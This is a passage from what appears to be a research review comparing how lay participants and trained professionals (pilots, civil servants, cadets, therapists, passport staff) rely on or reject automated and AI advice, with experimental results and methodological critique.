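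The experiment involved no AI, but one of its problems resembles the judgement an operator makes about an alarm. In a group where 1% of women have breast cancer, a test detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. The student estimates the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. The answer is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.095), or about 7.8%. Most people give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is.

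Students spent 39% longer on each question when the bonus was $130. These are the approximate shares who answered correctly, along with the largest improvement that the 95% confidence intervals allow:

| Task | Right with $1.30 bonus | Right with $130 bonus | Largest gain not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% | 18 points |
| Rare-event problem, as probabilities | 11% | 8% | 4 points |
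| Rare-event problem, as counts with a diagram | 25% | 33% | 18 points |
| Testing a rule about coloured cards | 19% | 14% | 3 points |
| Testing a rule about under-age drinking | 59% | 62% | 14 points |

Only the improvement on the puzzles was statistically significant. A sixth task measured anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. Of the six tasks, this may be the most similar to seeing a bad score from an AI, although these students could tell that the number was arbitrary. The number influenced them as strongly when the stakes were $130 as when they were $1.30.

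These results contradict the claim that people make such errors only because they lack a good enough reason to think. The larger bonus multiplied errors by a factor ranging from about 0.84 for the puzzles to 1.06 for the coloured cards. The economists and economics students whom Enke and colleagues surveyed had expected much more improvement, predicting on average that performance would improve by about 25% when the bonus went from small to very large.

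Enke and colleagues think many of the students lacked the right way of looking at the problem, which more effort does not easily provide. A person who stops to check their answer to one of the puzzles can see that the tempting answer is wrong, but a person who does not know how to combine the three numbers in the rare-event problem can spend another two minutes on it without making progress. Across all the tasks, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of getting it right.

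This suggests that, with AI advice, higher stakes should help most when a person knows enough to catch the error but might otherwise be careless. A radiologist who glances at a scan and agrees with the software could be in that position, unlike a participant who cannot tell a fake review from a genuine one. Since operators have more of the relevant knowledge, higher stakes could improve their performance more than they improved the students'. The Nairobi experiment cannot test this, because every task in it had a high error rate even with the large bonus.

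### Costs that a bonus leaves out

Even the $130 was a prize, so a student who missed it still received the fee for turning up, and nobody else suffered. An operator's mistake can end a career or injure someone, and no ethical experiment can threaten participants with either. The accuracy bonuses in crowdsourced studies therefore test effort more than liability.

They also tend to treat all errors alike. Haduong and Smith deducted the same $0.80 whether a participant passed a fake review or rejected a genuine one, but an operator may face very unequal costs. Let *p* be the probability of a fault, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Intervening is the better choice when the expected cost of doing nothing is higher:

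*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed fault and a false alarm are equally bad, an operator should intervene when a fault is more likely than not. If a missed fault is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1%. Suppose an AI gives the all-clear but the remaining evidence puts the chance of a fault at 5%. Even with equal skill and effort, a participant whose bonus treats both errors equally should accept the advice, while an operator with the 1% threshold should reject it.

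Experiments with laypeople that penalize all errors equally don't capture this difference between alarms and all-clears. Researchers could reproduce part of it by deducting more for some errors than for others, but fear of blame is harder to reproduce.

### When an evaluator can see reliance

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested one form of accountability in something close to a real job. Almog registered as an employer on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and hired 450 people with experience in data annotation or similar work. They sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After each first choice, they saw a recommendation from an AI that they knew to be right 85% of the time. If the recommendation differed from their choice, they could switch to it.

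Workers were paid $10, and 30% of them would be offered the job again for $20. A human resources specialist scored each worker to help decide who got the offer. In the control group, the specialist saw only the worker's final accuracy. In the other groups, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge how accurate they would be at the same task with the same kind of help.

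Workers who knew that their reliance on the AI was visible switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the control group, and were less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%). They spent about two seconds longer on their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate. In signal detection terms, they became more biased against the advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. That should reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance, and here it lowered overall accuracy because the AI was usually right.

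Almog's model of the decision explains why a sensible worker might do this. Let κ be the probability that the AI is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever their confidence in their own is below κ. If the evaluator marks people down for switching, the threshold falls to κ − λ, where λ is the penalty for one more switch divided by the reward for one more right answer.

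The workers' fear had some basis. Almog later asked rehired workers to rate one another, and tied each rater's pay to the future accuracy of the person they were matched with. Raters still gave lower ratings to people for using the AI, and treated three extra switches as slightly worse than one wrong answer, which makes λ a little over one third. With κ at 0.85, a worker rated this way would score best by keeping any answer they were more than about 52% sure of, even though the AI would often be more likely to be right.

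The effect remained even when the specialist was reassured that the workers had good track records. Almog let workers choose which quality their public feedback would emphasise. Those who expected the feedback to mention their AI use were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgement. In a companion experiment on Prolific, people used the AI less when others could see them using it, even though the observer's opinion did not affect their pay.

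Accountability may work differently for operators. The specialist saw only the total number of switches, and nobody had to justify a particular decision. Operators who have to explain each rejected recommendation are instead under pressure to accept the advice. An analyst would need to know what supervisors see and what they criticise before deciding whether accountability raises or lowers over-reliance. A later section covers experiments on accountability with students and pilots.

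### Tasks that people already know

Higher pay cannot make participants skilled within a half-hour session, but researchers can choose a task most people already do well. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers did this in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022). Their 132 Mechanical Turk workers sorted distorted photographs into the same 16 categories that Almog later used. Each worker had help from one of three AI classifiers on 192 images and worked alone on 64. One classifier was worse than people at the task, one was about as good, and one was better.

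The design was concurrent, meaning workers saw the advice alongside each problem, so agreeing with it was the easiest option. Even so, workers with the weakest classifier were more accurate than the classifier itself, and all three groups did better with advice than without it. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues conclude that their participants did not show automation bias.

Part of that conclusion depends on a very strict definition of automation bias. They compared participants with someone who always copies the AI, so any disagreement with the AI could count as evidence against automation bias. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of images, and a person accepts all its right answers and half its wrong ones, correcting the rest. That person scores 85%, well above the AI, but has an over-reliance rate of 50%.

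A second comparison is more convincing. The researchers calculated what accuracy would be if an image counted as correct whenever either the person or the AI could classify it correctly. Participants came close to this limit, which they could not have done if they had often switched from correct answers to wrong ones.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three reasons. People are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure. The workers had to state their confidence in each answer, which may have made them reconsider it. They also learned the correct answer after every image, so they could work out when the AI tended to fail. The screen also showed how confident the AI was in each category, and workers had to classify four out of five practice images correctly before they could begin.

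An operator usually has the expertise and has passed a much harder entry test, but rarely gets feedback on each decision. The experiment cannot show how well people would have done with expertise alone. Almog's results suggest caution. Workers in the control group, whom nobody was watching, scored 79.1% at a similar task. Copying the AI every time would have scored about 85%, so they relied on it too little.

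Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared a more familiar task with a less familiar one. They asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 to predict whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject. In the main experiment, each person predicted 32 cases, each before and after seeing the AI's prediction, which came either without an explanation or with one of four kinds.

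The effects of the explanations differed greatly between the tasks. According to a summary by Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, explanations that showed how much each fact had pushed the AI towards or away from its prediction led to more appropriate reliance only in the task people knew more about. A multiplier for explanations taken from an unfamiliar task could therefore be wrong for people who know their subject, even if it is accurate for the people in the experiment.

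However, predicting crime and identifying trees differ in many ways besides familiarity, so switching between them does not assign familiarity at random. Most people's knowledge of reoffending also comes from the news and general experience, and rarely from making predictions and finding out whether they were right, as a professional's might.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues avoided some of these problems by varying difficulty within one task. They chose 14 biographies whose subjects' occupations the AI got wrong, and measured each case's difficulty by how much people without AI help disagreed about it. Participants accepted the AI's wrong answer far more often in hard cases than in easy ones, though wrong advice did some harm even in the easiest cases. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI reduced over-reliance in the easy cases, but this benefit disappeared as the cases became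 harder.

An analyst can better match lay experiments to professional work by comparing tasks that are about equally hard for the people doing them. A scan that baffles a lay person may be easy for a radiologist, so an analyst may learn little about how they handle advice by comparing them on the same scan. A lay person looking at a slightly blurred bicycle could be a closer match for a radiologist's routine cases, and one judging hotel reviews could be a closer match for the hardest cases. These matches are approximate because they ignore differences in stakes and practice.

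### Feeling expert

Some online studies identify experts by asking participants to rate their own expertise. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, a study of AI systems that sometimes decline to give advice. They analysed data from 455 Prolific participants, who each made eight decisions about topics such as credit cards, debt and pensions. The 115 who rated their own financial skills highest counted as experts.

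One group received advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and received no advice on two of the first six decisions. In fact, the researchers chose those two at random. Both groups then received advice on the last two decisions, and accepted it at these rates:

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained | Change |
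|---|---|---|---|
| High self-rated expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Others | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, though the fall among the other participants was not significant on its own. If that fall is real, even the direction of the effect depends on who is using the system. An analyst who generalized from an ordinary lay sample, most of whom did not feel expert, would then predict the wrong direction for people who did. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own opinions, and that an AI that sometimes gives no advice offers them some relief.

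The AI in this experiment never gave wrong advice, so the 38.2% can't show that experts are harder to mislead. Each problem had two good answers, and the AI always recommended one of them. When a participant had chosen one good answer, the AI recommended the other, so refusing it did no harm. When a participant had chosen a bad answer, refusing the advice was a mistake. A low acceptance rate here can reflect stubbornness or indifference, but not the detection of an error in the advice.

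Wolczynski and colleagues state that their label does not imply professional qualification. This matters because feeling expert makes people less willing to defer to advice, good or bad, whereas training should help them get the answer right themselves.

Confidence is a poor measure of skill. The students in Nairobi rated their confidence in their puzzle answers at 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, but got 39% of the puzzles right. Before using a lay study's "expert" group as a stand-in for operators, an analyst should therefore check whether the researchers measured how well the group performed without the AI, and whether any of the advice was wrong.

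## Experiments in which lay people and professionals judge the same cases

A few researchers have given lay people and professionals the same cases and the same advice. This avoids the common problem of comparing results from different tasks. But researchers cannot randomly assign people to professions, so any other difference between the groups, including the year in which they took part, could also explain a gap in their results.

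### Advice from an algorithm or a person

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on the board of a secondary school that could keep only two of its three new teachers. Participants saw a personnel officer's written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that human consultants had, but all read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so the two kinds of evidence always conflicted. Dismissing the teacher with the lowest score counted as following the advice.

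| Participants | Date | Followed algorithm | Followed consultants | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
| 904 citizens | March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
| 1,345 civil servants | February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

The odds ratio is the odds of following the algorithm divided by the odds of following the consultants, so a value of 1 means the source made no difference. At rates this low, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two percentages.

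Alon-Barkat and Busuioc define automation bias as following an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice, and they found none in their three studies. It would therefore have been correct to predict from the citizens' results that civil servants would show no automation bias. But the civil servants followed the algorithm about half as often as the human experts, while the citizens treated the two sources alike. Comparing the civil servants' odds ratio with the pooled one for citizens (1.07) gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

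The absolute rate was similar in the second and third studies for the consultants' advice (9.5% and 8.6%) but not for the algorithm's (10.8% and 4.8%). None of these figures measures over-reliance, because no choice of teacher was objectively correct. If the scores were 95% accurate, the large majority who overrode them may have been wrong.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, also gave people identical advice under different labels. Their fourth experiment compared 301 Mechanical Turk workers with 70 US national security professionals, mostly government employees or contractors. Everyone guessed a man's weight from a photograph and gave the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyberattack that year, and Britain formally starting to leave the European Union by July 2017.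 They then saw advice and could revise their answers. The outcome was the weight they gave to the advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 140 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 10/23, or 43%.

The lay participants gave more weight to an algorithm than to people. In an earlier experiment with the same photograph, 202 other lay participants gave the advice a weight of 45% when it came from an algorithm and 30% when it came from people. The professionals did not share this preference and largely discounted both sources, giving them less than the weight of about 30% that is usual in research on advice. Averaged over the four tasks, the gap between the two groups was 0.60 standard deviations, which is moderately large.

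The effect of labelling advice as an algorithm's varies between groups of lay people, so an analyst has no consistent lay result to apply to professionals. The label did not change the advice's influence on Dutch citizens, increased it among American crowdworkers, and reduced it among Dutch civil servants.

### The childcare benefits scandal

In their second and third studies, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname for the teacher with the lowest score, while others saw El Amrani, a name common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent and combined those who saw the algorithm's advice with those who saw the consultants'.

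| Participants | Dismissed her, Dutch name | Dismissed her, Moroccan name | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 792 citizens | 8.6% | 12.3% | 1.50 (0.95–2.40) |
| 1,203 civil servants | 8.3% | 5.0% | 0.57 (0.35–0.91) |

Citizens were more likely to follow a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name, while civil servants were less likely to. The citizens' result is only marginally significant (p = 0.083, or 0.042 on the preregistered one-sided test). There is much stronger evidence for the difference between the two groups, with a p-value of about 0.004 when their odds ratios are compared.

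For the teacher with a Dutch name, the average rates of following advice were similar, at 8.6% for citizens and 8.3% for civil servants, only because two opposite differences cancelled out. Citizens followed the algorithm more often than civil servants did (10.6% versus 5.9%) and the consultants less often (6.2% versus 10.7%). The similar averages therefore don't show that the absolute rate transferred from citizens to civil servants.

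Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think a scandal explains why the civil servants behaved differently. The Dutch tax authority had used a learning algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for checking, with nationality as one of its criteria, and officials had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them with Moroccan, Turkish or Antillean roots. A parliamentary report appeared in December 2020, the government resigned in mid-January 2021, and the survey of civil servants began on 2 February. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

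The survey offers some support for this explanation, at least for the distrust of algorithms. The 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm 6.9% of the time and the consultants 8.8%, not a significant difference. Assuming an even split between the two kinds of advice, the figures for the other 847 were about 3.5% and 8.5%. However, the difference between the subgroups could be due to chance, and people who follow news about government algorithms may differ in other ways.

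A rival explanation is that civil servants' training or experience helps them resist prejudice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this, because other research has found discrimination by highly educated officials. They take more seriously the possibility that the civil servants wanted to look unprejudiced, especially because the invitation came from a panel linked to the government.

The studies tested citizens before the scandal and civil servants after it, so they cannot separate the effect of the scandal from that of the profession. Doing so would also require civil servants tested before the scandal and citizens tested after it. If citizens had also taken part in February 2021 and shown the same reversal, the scandal would be the likely cause. If they had still penalised the teacher with the Moroccan name, the profession would seem more important. The civil servants were also older than the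 citizens in the second study (55 on average, compared with 47), and more of them were highly educated (71%, compared with 49%). Their survey had no attention check, and all of them saw the version in which the teacher with the lowest score had the best evaluation.

The civil servants also differ from professional operators. They worked for ministries, municipalities, water boards, the police and similar bodies, and deciding which teachers to keep was not their job. Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so the citizens arguably resembled the real decision-makers as closely as the civil servants did.

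If the scandal is the right explanation, a well-publicised failure could change how professionals respond to advice within weeks. An analyst would then need to know when a study took place as well as who took part.

### Accepting wrong advice

Two other experiments used tasks with correct answers, so the researchers could tell when the advice was wrong. In the larger one, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in an earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Those participants had done the same task in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries.

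Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. In most trials, they then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The main analysis used only the five easier aircraft, for which a careful look was enough to tell whether the advice was right.

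The public switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The denominators (1,592 and 516) appear to include trials in which the AI was right, which would roughly halve both rates. A regression restricted to wrong advice estimates the rates at 18.2% for the public (95% interval 15.0% to 21.3%) and 8.3% for the cadets (4.4% to 12.1%). The cadets switched less often, as an analyst would expect from their training, but the public's absolute rate did not match theirs, which was 0.46 times as high.

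These rates include only people who switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. The cadets were more accurate in practice rounds (77%, compared with 52%), so they probably started with more right answers, yet they switched away from fewer of them. The gap among people who started with the right answer is therefore probably wider than the regression suggests. This counts against the idea, suggested by Berger and colleagues' data, that skilled people handle disagreements with an AI much as unskilled people do.

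Kahn and colleagues favour training as the explanation, although they say they cannot prove it. Cadets study military technology and learn about the limits of AI. But the regression also included practice accuracy and a measure of people's knowledge and experience of AI, and neither significantly predicted errors. The comparison has the same weakness as the Dutch one, because the professional group took part three years later, after AI tools had become more familiar. The cadets were also American and 72% male, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 43% male. As trainees, the cadets had no career experience of identifying real aircraft.

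The experiment also varied the description of the advisor. Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when they read that the advisor had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way, a ratio of about 1.8. For the matched public group, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%, a ratio of about 1.0. From the public's results alone, one would have concluded that such descriptions do not matter. Whether the advisor was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group, so that finding did carry over from the public to the cadets.

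*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested professionals who were much closer to real operators, but only seven of them. These seven therapists, who averaged nearly 13 years' experience in stroke rehabilitation, and ten university students with none watched videos of stroke survivors exercising. They rated the quality of each movement, saw an AI's rating and gave a final one. In one condition, the AI showed the three measurements that had influenced its rating most, such as how far the elbow bent. The other condition added a counterfactual explanation, which described how those measurements would have to change for the AI to give a different rating.

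The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false positives and here runs from 0 to 100. Wrong advice lowered it by these amounts:

| Participants | Measurements only | With counterfactuals | Multiplier for counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 therapists | 8.6 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| 10 lay participants | 18.0 | 14.0 | 0.78 |

Wrong advice harmed both groups, especially the lay participants, and counterfactuals reduced the harm for both. The direction of the effect transferred to the therapists, but applying the lay multiplier to their loss of 8.6 points would predict a loss of 6.7 with counterfactuals, more than twice the real figure. Subtracting the lay improvement of 4.0 points gives a somewhat closer prediction of 4.6. Both predictions are cautious because they overestimate the loss, unlike the multiplier's prediction in the driving example.

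Therapists agreed with wrong advice 11 fewer times with counterfactuals than without them, and lay participants 28 fewer times. Lee and Chew divide these numbers by all the decisions in each condition, 56 for therapists and 80 for lay participants. Only wrong advice can lead to over-reliance, and the AI was wrong in five of every eight cases, so the denominators should be 35 and 50. With these denominators, over-reliance fell by 31 percentage points among therapists and 56 among lay participants. Without counterfactuals, therapists had therefore accepted at least 31% of wrong advice and lay participants at least 56%.

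These figures are hard to reconcile with the F1 scores. Lay participants made 28 more correct decisions out of 50, yet the harm from wrong advice shrank by only 4 points, possibly because the videos in the counterfactual condition were easier to judge. With seven therapists, a few unusual videos or one unusually stubborn participant could shift any of these numbers. The correct ratings also came from a therapist, which may have favoured people with the same training.

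### Rejecting good advice

Counterfactuals had a cost that fell more heavily on the therapists. They rejected right advice 6 more times out of 21, an increase of 29 percentage points, while lay participants rejected it 4 more times out of 30, an increase of 13. In an experiment where the AI is usually wrong, more scepticism is bound to look good. Let *e* be the AI's error rate. If these changes held at other error rates, counterfactuals would improve the therapists' decisions only when

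0.31*e* > 0.29(1 − *e*), or *e* > 48%

For lay participants, the threshold would be an AI error rate of about 19%. If the AI were wrong 30% of the time, showing counterfactuals would be justified for lay users but not for therapists. The counts are too small to trust these thresholds, but the example illustrates how researchers relying on a lay study could recommend a safeguard that makes professionals less accurate.

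Logg and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that professionals lose accuracy by ignoring advice. They measured the error of each forecast with the Brier score, which ranges from 0 to 2 and equals 2(1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability a person gave to what actually happened. Lay participants and professionals were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but lay participants were more accurate when it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues attribute this difference to the professionals' discounting of the algorithm's advice.

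This rests on three events, and the advice was good for only some of them:

| Event | Probability in the advice | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla deliveries above 80,000 | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| Sanctions over a cyberattack | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| Britain starting to leave the EU | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The average score is 0.68, whereas answering 50% every time would have scored 0.50, so the advice that the professionals discounted was worse overall than no forecast at all. The average also depends heavily on timing. The sanctions came on 29 December 2016. Had they come three days later, they would have missed the deadline, and the score for that piece of advice would have been 0.03 instead of 1.55. The finding that professionals gave advice less weight is solid, but establishing how much this reduces their accuracy would take many more forecasts.

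Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures probably do not measure under-reliance. The advice was correct in roughly half of the AI trials, so a rate of 44.4% of all trials would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten pieces of correct advice. Since cadets were usually right on their own, many of these "rejections" must be trials in which they already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

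### The claim that novices over-rely and experts under-rely

Reviews often summarize research on expertise and AI advice in one sentence. Wolczynski and colleagues, for example, write that experts tend to discount even superior recommendations, while novices tend to follow even poor ones. This could mean that novices accept too much advice and experts too little, or only that novices accept more than experts do. The evidence for these two claims is very different.

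The stronger reading is wrong for both lay people and professionals. About 80% of the Dutch citizens dismissed the teacher with the worst evaluation, although they had read that the conflicting scores were 95% accurate. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, lay participants gave 34% weight to an algorithm that averaged 314 people's estimates, when they should have simply adopted its answer. These novices relied too little on the advice, while the therapists, who were experts, did worse after seeing wrong advice.

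The evidence that lay people over-rely on AI advice more than professionals do is stronger than the evidence that professionals reject more good advice. In the only two of the four experiments that can test over-reliance, lay people lost more accuracy than therapists to wrong advice and switched to wrong answers about twice as often as cadets. The evidence that professionals reject more good advice comes mainly from the national security professionals. The Dutch studies cannot test this because their cases had no correct answer, and the West Point study did not measure it properly.

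All four results fit the simpler description that professionals change their minds less in response to an algorithm, whether it is right or wrong. This doesn't require them to be better at telling good advice from bad, although the therapists and cadets may well have been. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to confidence. The results for the national security professionals are at least compatible with that view, since two of their four tasks, guessing a stranger's weight and forecasting car sales, had nothing to do with their field.

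Dividing people into novices and experts may also hide the effect of moderate experience. Allen and Choudhury argue in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* that experience makes people better at spotting an algorithm's mistakes but also more averse to its accurate advice, so people with moderate experience should work best with an algorithm. If that is right, studies that compare beginners with veterans could find little difference between them and miss the group that does better than both. West Point cadets have training but have not yet begun their careers, so the multiplier of 0.46 may not hold for officers with twenty years of service.

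## Students and trained operators in monitoring and screening tasks

Pilots, passport officers and radiologists spend much of their working time looking for rare problems. Psychologists have tested these professionals and have also given untrained people simplified versions of the work, which provides more comparisons like the one between the public and the West Point cadets. Of these professionals, only the passport officers worked from the output of an AI system, a face recognition program. The cockpit studies used older automation that followed fixed rules or a script, and most studies of rare targets gave people no aid.

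### False messages in the cockpit

*Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the student experiment, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates flew a simplified aircraft on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed one button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed others when a gauge moved into its red zone. The eight flights, of about eight minutes each, contained 100 waypoint and gauge events.

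Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers scripted it to miss six real events and to give six instructions that the map or gauges contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right, so they could have avoided every resulting error by checking them.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six false instructions, or 65%. Only one of them followed none, and nine of the 39 in the analysis followed all six. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% as the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events, but the averages imply 59%.)

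The aid multiplied omission errors by nearly 14. That was possible only because students rarely missed anything without it.

Even so, the aid helped overall, with aided students responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events and unaided students to 83.7. Aided students gained about 11.2 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about 6.2 on the 12 that it did not. If those effects stayed the same at other failure rates, the aid would improve overall accuracy as long as it failed on fewer than about 20% of events. But this calculation gives every event equal weight, which a safety analyst could not do.

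The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, so they did not follow it because they overrated it. A person can apparently know that a system is imperfect and still stop checking it. The students who followed the most false instructions tended to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task (a correlation of 0.66).

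Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), studied professional pilots in a simulator with a "glass cockpit", where computer screens replace most dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded the pilots of five indicators of an engine fire besides the crew alerting system, then later made that system announce a fire that did not exist.

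Almost all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their stated policy was sound but did not predict what they did, so interviewing them would have led an analyst to badly underestimate their error rate.

Both students and pilots followed automated messages when better evidence was available, so the direction of the students' result holds for pilots. However, pilots followed this alarm at a higher rate than the students' 65%. An analyst who used 65% as a cautious estimate for pilots, assuming that trained people must do better, would have underestimated the pilots' rate.

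In both tasks, an aid that is usually right gives a false instruction, and a person can detect the error by checking elsewhere on the display. The tasks differ in almost every other way. The students' figure averages six routine prompts, each calling for a harmless button press, whereas the pilots' figure comes from one dramatic alarm. The students had learned their task that day and saw the aid fail repeatedly. Pilots have trained for years to respond to fire warnings, and they usually have years of experience in which such warnings were worth obeying.

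The two possible errors also differ in severity. An airliner can fly with one engine shut down, but ignoring an engine fire could destroy it, so some of the pilots' apparent over-reliance may be caution. But the pilots judged shutting down the engine to be the less safe choice, which is evidence against this explanation. Either way, the near-100% rate was for alarms of this kind, so it is weak evidence of how often pilots would accept a false all-clear.

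Omission errors are harder to compare between students and pilots. Researchers have documented them in both groups, but Aviation Today describes the 1999 student experiment as the first to compare the same cockpit tasks with and without an aid. Without an unaided group, researchers can't tell how many of the pilots' omissions the automation caused. There is some comparative evidence for commission errors. In a separate study that Aviation Today mentions, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically.

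### Accountability and second crew members

If people check less because they have handed over responsibility, holding them accountable for the result should help. Consistent with this, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on pilots. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

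One plausible reason for the difference is that pilots are already accountable, with a licence, an employer and passengers to think about. Students in an experiment normally answer to nobody, so they may change their behaviour a good deal when told that someone will ask for their reasons. If so, an accountability experiment with lay participants measures the effect of introducing accountability that operators already have, and applying its multiplier to an operator's estimated error rate would count that effect twice. However, the result for pilots who felt accountable is only a correlation. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

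Another obvious safeguard is a second person. In the second experiment in Skitka's report, 144 students did the same flight task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student acted as pilot and pressed all the buttons. The other helped monitor the displays while working through two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions.

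On average, the students missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the false instructions. Pairs did no better than students working alone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the same conclusion about teams and solo performers in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*.

A simple risk model would have predicted a large benefit from adding a second person. If two people each accept a false instruction 54% of the time, check independently, and can each stop the error, they should let through only 0.54 × 0.54, or 29%, of false instructions. Pairs let through well over 29%, so the two students' checks could not have been both independent and effective. Skitka discusses social loafing, people's tendency to put in less effort on shared tasks, as one reason a second person might not help. The same doubt applies wherever an analyst treats one operator as an independent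 check on another who sees the same display, including in a reactor control room.

It is unclear how far this applies to professional crews. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA study in which pairs of pilots also showed automation bias, but that study included no pilots working alone, so it could not measure the effect of having a second pilot. Airline crews train to cross-check each other, and a co-pilot has more standing to object than a student doing arithmetic problems.

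The student experiment also compared three kinds of training:

| What students learned before the task | False instructions followed, out of 6 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 | 64% |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 | 55% |
| They must check, and why people tend not to | 2.59 | 43% |

Students who learned about automation bias followed significantly fewer false instructions than either of the other groups. Telling students only that they must check produced no significant improvement, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen. Nothing reduced omission errors, probably because people can check a false instruction but have no cue to look for an event the aid doesn't report. Operators who have taken a course on automation bias could therefore still miss about as many unreported events as before.

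### Face recognition at the passport office

The passport experiment adds an AI system to the comparison and divides the professionals into two groups. When someone applies for an Australian passport, face recognition software compares the new photograph with those of existing passport holders and lists the most similar faces. An officer then decides whether any of the faces is the applicant's, because a match under a different name suggests fraud. The software does not recommend a candidate, so the officer has to work harder than someone who receives a yes-or-no verdict.

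White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, built a test from real passport photographs and the commercial software that the officers used at work. Each screen showed an applicant and eight candidates whom the software had picked from more than a million people. On half the screens, the researchers replaced the least similar candidate with a photograph of the applicant taken about six to ten years earlier on average. Participants had 18 seconds to select the matching face or answer that none matched.

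The study tested untrained people and two kinds of passport staff. Review officers check an average of 60 of these lists a day as part of processing applications, and had received little training in comparing faces. Facial examiners are specialists who compare photographs in detail when fraud is suspected.

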